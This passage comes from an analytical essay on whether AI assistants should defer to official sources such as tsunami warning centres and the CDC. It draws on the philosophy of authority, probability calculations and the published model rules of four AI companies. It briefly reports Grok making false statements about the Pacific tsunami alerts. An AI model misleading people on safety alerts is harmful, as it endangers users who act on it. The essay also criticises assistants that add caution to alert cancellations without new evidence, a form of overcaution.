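2. They revise their statements as new measurements arrive, so an assistant that follows them also corrects its own answers.
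3. People act sooner when the messages they receive agree.
4. One assistant answers many people at once, so its own mistake can mislead all of them.

If all four hold, an assistant does best to give the current official statement as its answer.

### Objections to the premises

An agency can hold good data and still publish claims that don't reflect it. The CDC had the studies on vaccines and autism in November 2025, but political appointees wrote its page on the subject. A defender of deference can reply that this problem mostly affects statements that interpret evidence. An assistant can read the Danish vaccine studies itself, but it can't read a tide gauge unless someone has connected it to one. The premise about vetted data is therefore much stronger for wave heights than for the causes of autism.

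Agencies also revise slowly when a revision means admitting a mistake. NASA could halve its estimate of the impact risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 overnight without embarrassment, because it had told everyone to expect changes. WHO had labelled its denial that COVID-19 was airborne a "fact", and took 21 months to use the word "airborne". Supporters of deference usually reply that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others. Both aerosol scientists and people who blamed 5G contradicted WHO in 2020. This is a good reason not to believe every dissenter, but an assistant can still report serious ones.

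Consistent messages make people more likely to act, whether or not the messages are correct. When officials issue a warning, an assistant can often avoid choosing between consistency and accuracy by repeating the official instruction and adding its doubts about the facts behind it. This would not have worked in L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake, because the official message gave people a reason to do nothing.

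The premise about scale also applies to official sources, since deference spreads their mistakes to everyone. Suppose a million people ask the same yes-or-no question in each of 20 emergencies. If the assistant always repeats an official source that is right 95% of the time, all million get a wrong answer in one emergency. If it answers independently, is right 80% of the time and makes its errors at random, 200,000 people get a wrong answer in every emergency, or four million in all. Random errors would at least give neighbours with different answers a reason to check. But users of one assistant all rely on the same model, so its errors are unlikely to be random. Different models also share mistakes. In the tests with satellite images, a majority vote across 27 models removed little of the error.

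Another objection is that if assistants repeat an agency's page to hundreds of millions of people, a politician who wants to change public opinion has more to gain from editing that page. Developers can make exceptions, but then they have to judge agencies, which a simple rule of deference was meant to avoid.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons once an authority has spoken. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's decision replaces the reasons it was based on. He used the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. They shouldn't weigh the decision alongside their original arguments, because the arbitrator has already taken those arguments into account. In Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on their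 own reasons by following it than by working things out for themselves.

Raz wrote mainly about what people should do. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended the idea to what they should believe. She argued that if someone has good grounds to think they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by their own efforts, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the question.

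Jennifer Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with everything else they know, rather than let it replace their own reasons. She worries mainly that someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no basis for recognising an outrageous claim. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), she argues that such deference leaves people exposed to experts who abuse their position.

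A defender of replacement can answer that it still allows people to stop trusting an authority. If an assistant learns that appointees rewrote the CDC's page without the agency's scientists, it no longer has grounds to follow the page, whatever it thinks about vaccines. This answer works when the assistant has such information about the authority, but it helps less when the only reason for doubt is the claim itself.

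Raz's point about arbitrators is still useful to someone who prefers weighing official statements as evidence to deferring to them. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center reads tide gauges before it cancels an alert. If an assistant takes the cancellation as evidence and then adds the same gauge readings from a news report, it counts them twice. A user's report that the harbour is draining right now can count as additional evidence, because the centre may not have known about it. An assistant that weighs evidence should therefore ask what the official source had already considered and add only new information.

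Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, though he left open whether a clear mistake frees people from an authority. In his example of a long addition, the total may be thousands out and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is obvious, however small. A tsunami bulletin that puts the first wave before the earthquake contains a clear mistake, which an assistant can point out without knowing oceanography. A forecast that is two metres too low may be a much worse mistake, but an assistant cannot detect it from the bulletin.

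### What to do when the two disagree

Suppose an official source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and an assistant 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Official source right** | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| **Official source wrong** | 400 | 100 |

They disagree on 2,300 questions, and the official source is right on 1,900 of those, or 83%. An assistant that knows nothing else about a disagreement will therefore side with the official source whether it defers or weighs the two answers, so the philosophical dispute matters only when the assistant knows something about the particular case.

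In the table, deferring every time gives 95% accuracy. An assistant that could pick out the 400 cases in which it was right and the official source wrong would reach 99%, while one that always trusted itself would fall to 80%. If the assistant departs from the official source in a random tenth of their disagreements, or 230 cases, it corrects 40 errors, introduces 190, and ends up at 93.5%. To break even, it has to be right in at least half of the cases it picks, but it is right in only 17% of all disagreements. Confidence is therefore a good reason to depart from the official source only if it reliably identifies the cases in which the assistant is right.

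Specific evidence can justify departing from the official source in two ways. First, it can support the assistant's answer. The odds in favour of the official source are 1,900 to 400, or 4.75 to 1, so new evidence has to be more than 4.75 times as likely if the assistant is right as if the official source is. Second, evidence can show that the official source is less reliable than usual on this question. If the assistant's only copy of a bulletin is so old that it's right just 75% of the time, the official answer is correct in only 43% of disagreements, and the assistant should trust its own answer slightly more than the bulletin's. Fetching a new copy would be better still.

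The assistant's errors are unlikely to be independent of the official source's, because an assistant learns much of what it knows from official sources. If the accuracies stay the same but both are wrong on 400 questions instead of 100, the assistant is right and the official source wrong on only 100 questions, while the reverse is true on 1,600. The official source is then right in 94% of disagreements. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the errors are independent, a shared answer is right 98.7% of the time, but here the figure is 95.2%, hardly better than the official source alone.

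### When one mistake costs more than the other

It is sometimes better to act on a less probable answer. Suppose that returning to the shore while the danger continues is 100 times as bad as staying away after it has passed, and let *p* be the chance that the danger continues. The expected harm is 100*p* from returning and 1 − *p* from staying away. Staying away is therefore better when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%).

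Suppose the official source says a tsunami alert is over and the assistant disagrees. With the figures above and a 50% chance of danger beforehand, the chance that the danger continues is 17%. The official source is probably right, but people should still stay away. Even if both say the alert is over, the chance of danger is 1.3%, just above the threshold. A source that is right 95% of the time is not accurate enough to send people back to a beach, because its all-clears have to be right more than 99% of the time.

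Warning centres probably meet that standard, since they cancel only after waves have fallen below a set height. If a cancellation is right 99.9% of the time, an assistant needs evidence about 10 times as likely if the area is dangerous as if it is safe to justify advising people to stay away. Contradicting a warning takes far stronger evidence. If the warning is right 95% of the time, the odds of danger are 19 to 1. To bring the chance of danger down to 1%, an assistant would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely if the area is safe as if it is dangerous, and almost nothing a user types into a chat could be that strong.

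This does not justify adding caution to every cancellation, because the centre has already allowed for the unequal losses by keeping its alert in force until the waves are small. An assistant that advises people to wait another hour without new evidence is counting those losses twice. The ratio of 100 is also an assumption, and the real ratio varies from person to person. Leaving home is much harder on a hospital patient than on a surfer. If wrongly returning is only 20 times as bad as wrongly staying away, the threshold rises to about 5%.

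The calculation also has to include the risks on both sides. Refusing a measles vaccine leaves a child at risk of measles, so it isn't a safe option in the way that staying away from the beach is. A parent who reasons that even a 1% chance of the vaccine causing autism is enough to refuse it has left out that risk.

### Whether capable models still need to defer

By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. It may seem odd to ask such a system to repeat an agency's bulletin when it could reach its own conclusion.

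But a proof can be worked out from definitions and known results, while the height of the water at Kahului at 8:09 p.m. has to be measured. Better reasoning doesn't give a model access to measurements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the standing instructions the company published in September for its best generally available model, gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. However well it reasons, Fable 5.1 could not know from training that an earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach on 28 November.

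A model's training data may not include recent events, even those at the company that made it. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks Anthropic's prompts, quotes the prompt for Claude Opus 5. The model's training data ended before Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, so the company had to add a notice about these events to the prompt. In it, Anthropic states that the model knows about the events "only from this notice" and tells it to check for newer information when it can search.

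The objection is stronger if developers give a model the measurements. Many tide gauges and seismometers publish their readings online, so an assistant connected to them could monitor them directly. It would still lack some of the vetting, such as the checks that analysts of 2024 YR4 made by email and phone. Nobody could have predicted whether a model reading the signals behind the Nevada false alert would have made the same mistake as the official software or noticed that other stations were quiet.

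Developers still pair strong models with vetted sources. In November 2026, OpenAI offered healthcare versions of its Astra and Sol models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This commercial choice may partly reflect customers' wish for citations, but the company evidently saw value in adding the evidence.

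Showing that an assistant can safely overrule a warning centre would also take a long time. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 independent correct calls in a row, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would have just under a 5% chance of achieving that (0.99^299). At ten major tsunami alerts a year, this would take about 30 years. Testers could speed this up by replaying old alerts, but they would have to be sure that the model had not learned the outcomes in training.

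On some questions, though, the capability objection is largely right. The studies on MMR and autism are public, and a capable model doesn't need the CDC to interpret them. Better reasoning also makes deference safer, because a model that reads carefully is less likely to apply a cancellation issued for Guam to Hawaii. So as models improve, they have less reason to defer on interpretation and become better at deferring on measurements.

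### What AI companies publish about official sources

AI companies publish some of the rules they give their models. The rules below differ in emphasis, but none treats a government agency as the standard of truth, the way YouTube treated health authorities in 2020.

On factual questions, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the company's assistant to use reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several views, the assistant should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which is closer to weighing views than to deferring to official sources. The *Model Spec* also lists outdated information as a reason for uncertainty and asks for more caution when a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

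One of its examples is about the population of Paraguay. The approved reply comes from a web search and cites Worldometer, a private statistics site that had reworked United Nations data. The rejected reply gives a figure from the 2022 national census, which OpenAI marks as probably out of date. The census is the more official source, but OpenAI prefers the more recent figure here. For a tsunami, preferring recent information would rarely conflict with preferring official sources, because the newest reliable information usually comes from the warning centre.

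OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't distinguish between wrongly saying an alert is over and wrongly saying it is still in force, though the general request for caution could cover the difference. In August 2026 the company updated the document to clarify, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This guidance matters for questions such as "What can we learn from the 2025 Carson City earthquake?"

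In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Of the four companies, Anthropic addresses deference most directly, and it favours weighing the evidence over deferring to official sources.

Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should answer questions about news with what it knew at its cutoff, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. It "neither confirms nor denies" later claims that it can't verify. Someone in Ilwaco who asked about the sirens would therefore get a suggestion to turn on web search, which is honest but less useful than the name of the warning centre. Anthropic does name sources on other subjects. The prompt lists DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki for people who ask about illegal drugs,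 and none of these is a government body. It also replaces a disconnected eating disorder helpline with another. Anthropic could name official hazard sources in the same way.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used with search on. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a missing rule, it replied that its instructions on web search and citations were in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic says. Outsiders therefore can't read the instructions used with search on, which matter most during an emergency.

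Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should be factually accurate and give several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Whether vaccines cause autism is a hard case because politicians dispute what specialists regard as settled. Read literally, the guideline lets Claude answer plainly, because there is an empirical consensus. Anthropic's test of even-handedness wouldn't show whether Claude does so, because it compares how helpfully a model responds to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A model could do well by writing equally good essays for and against a false claim.

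Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app, as of 2025, state that it should not produce factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The examples include erroneous disaster alerts and medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. Google is the only one of the four to mention disaster alerts. But the guidelines don't specify which source Gemini should follow to avoid these errors. Under the standard for medical information, Gemini should side with the specialists over the CDC's vaccine page.

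In 2025, xAI moved furthest away from deference. That spring, it updated Grok's prompt to warn against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). By July, xAI was instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The Decoder reported that Grok 4's prompt included an instruction to use sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" for contentious topics. Grok made false statements about the Pacific tsunami alerts, also in July, but there is no evidence that these instructions caused them.

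An assistant told not to defer *automatically* can still weigh official sources against other evidence, and that instruction could have served users well in the case of the CDC's vaccine page. But it suits tsunami alerts poorly, because the warning centre's current message is nearly always the best evidence available and users have no time to read a survey of stakeholders' views.

| Company | Official sources | Independent judgement | Disputed claims |
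|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Asks for "reliable sources" without singling out agencies | Favour the best-supported position and state uncertainty | Cover views in proportion to acceptance and evidence |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | May be contradicted if the evidence warrants it | Match confidence to the evidence | Several perspectives where consensus is lacking |
| Google, 2025 | No general rule of deference | Avoid harmful errors, including false disaster alerts | Follow scientific or medical consensus on health |
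| xAI, 2025 | No automatic deference to mainstream authority | Unpopular claims allowed if well supported | Sources from all parties |

These rules are mostly about what to believe. They leave out practical details that determine whether an answer about a hazard is right, such as which tsunami centre covers which coast, how old a bulletin may be, and what evidence an assistant needs before telling someone that an alert is over.
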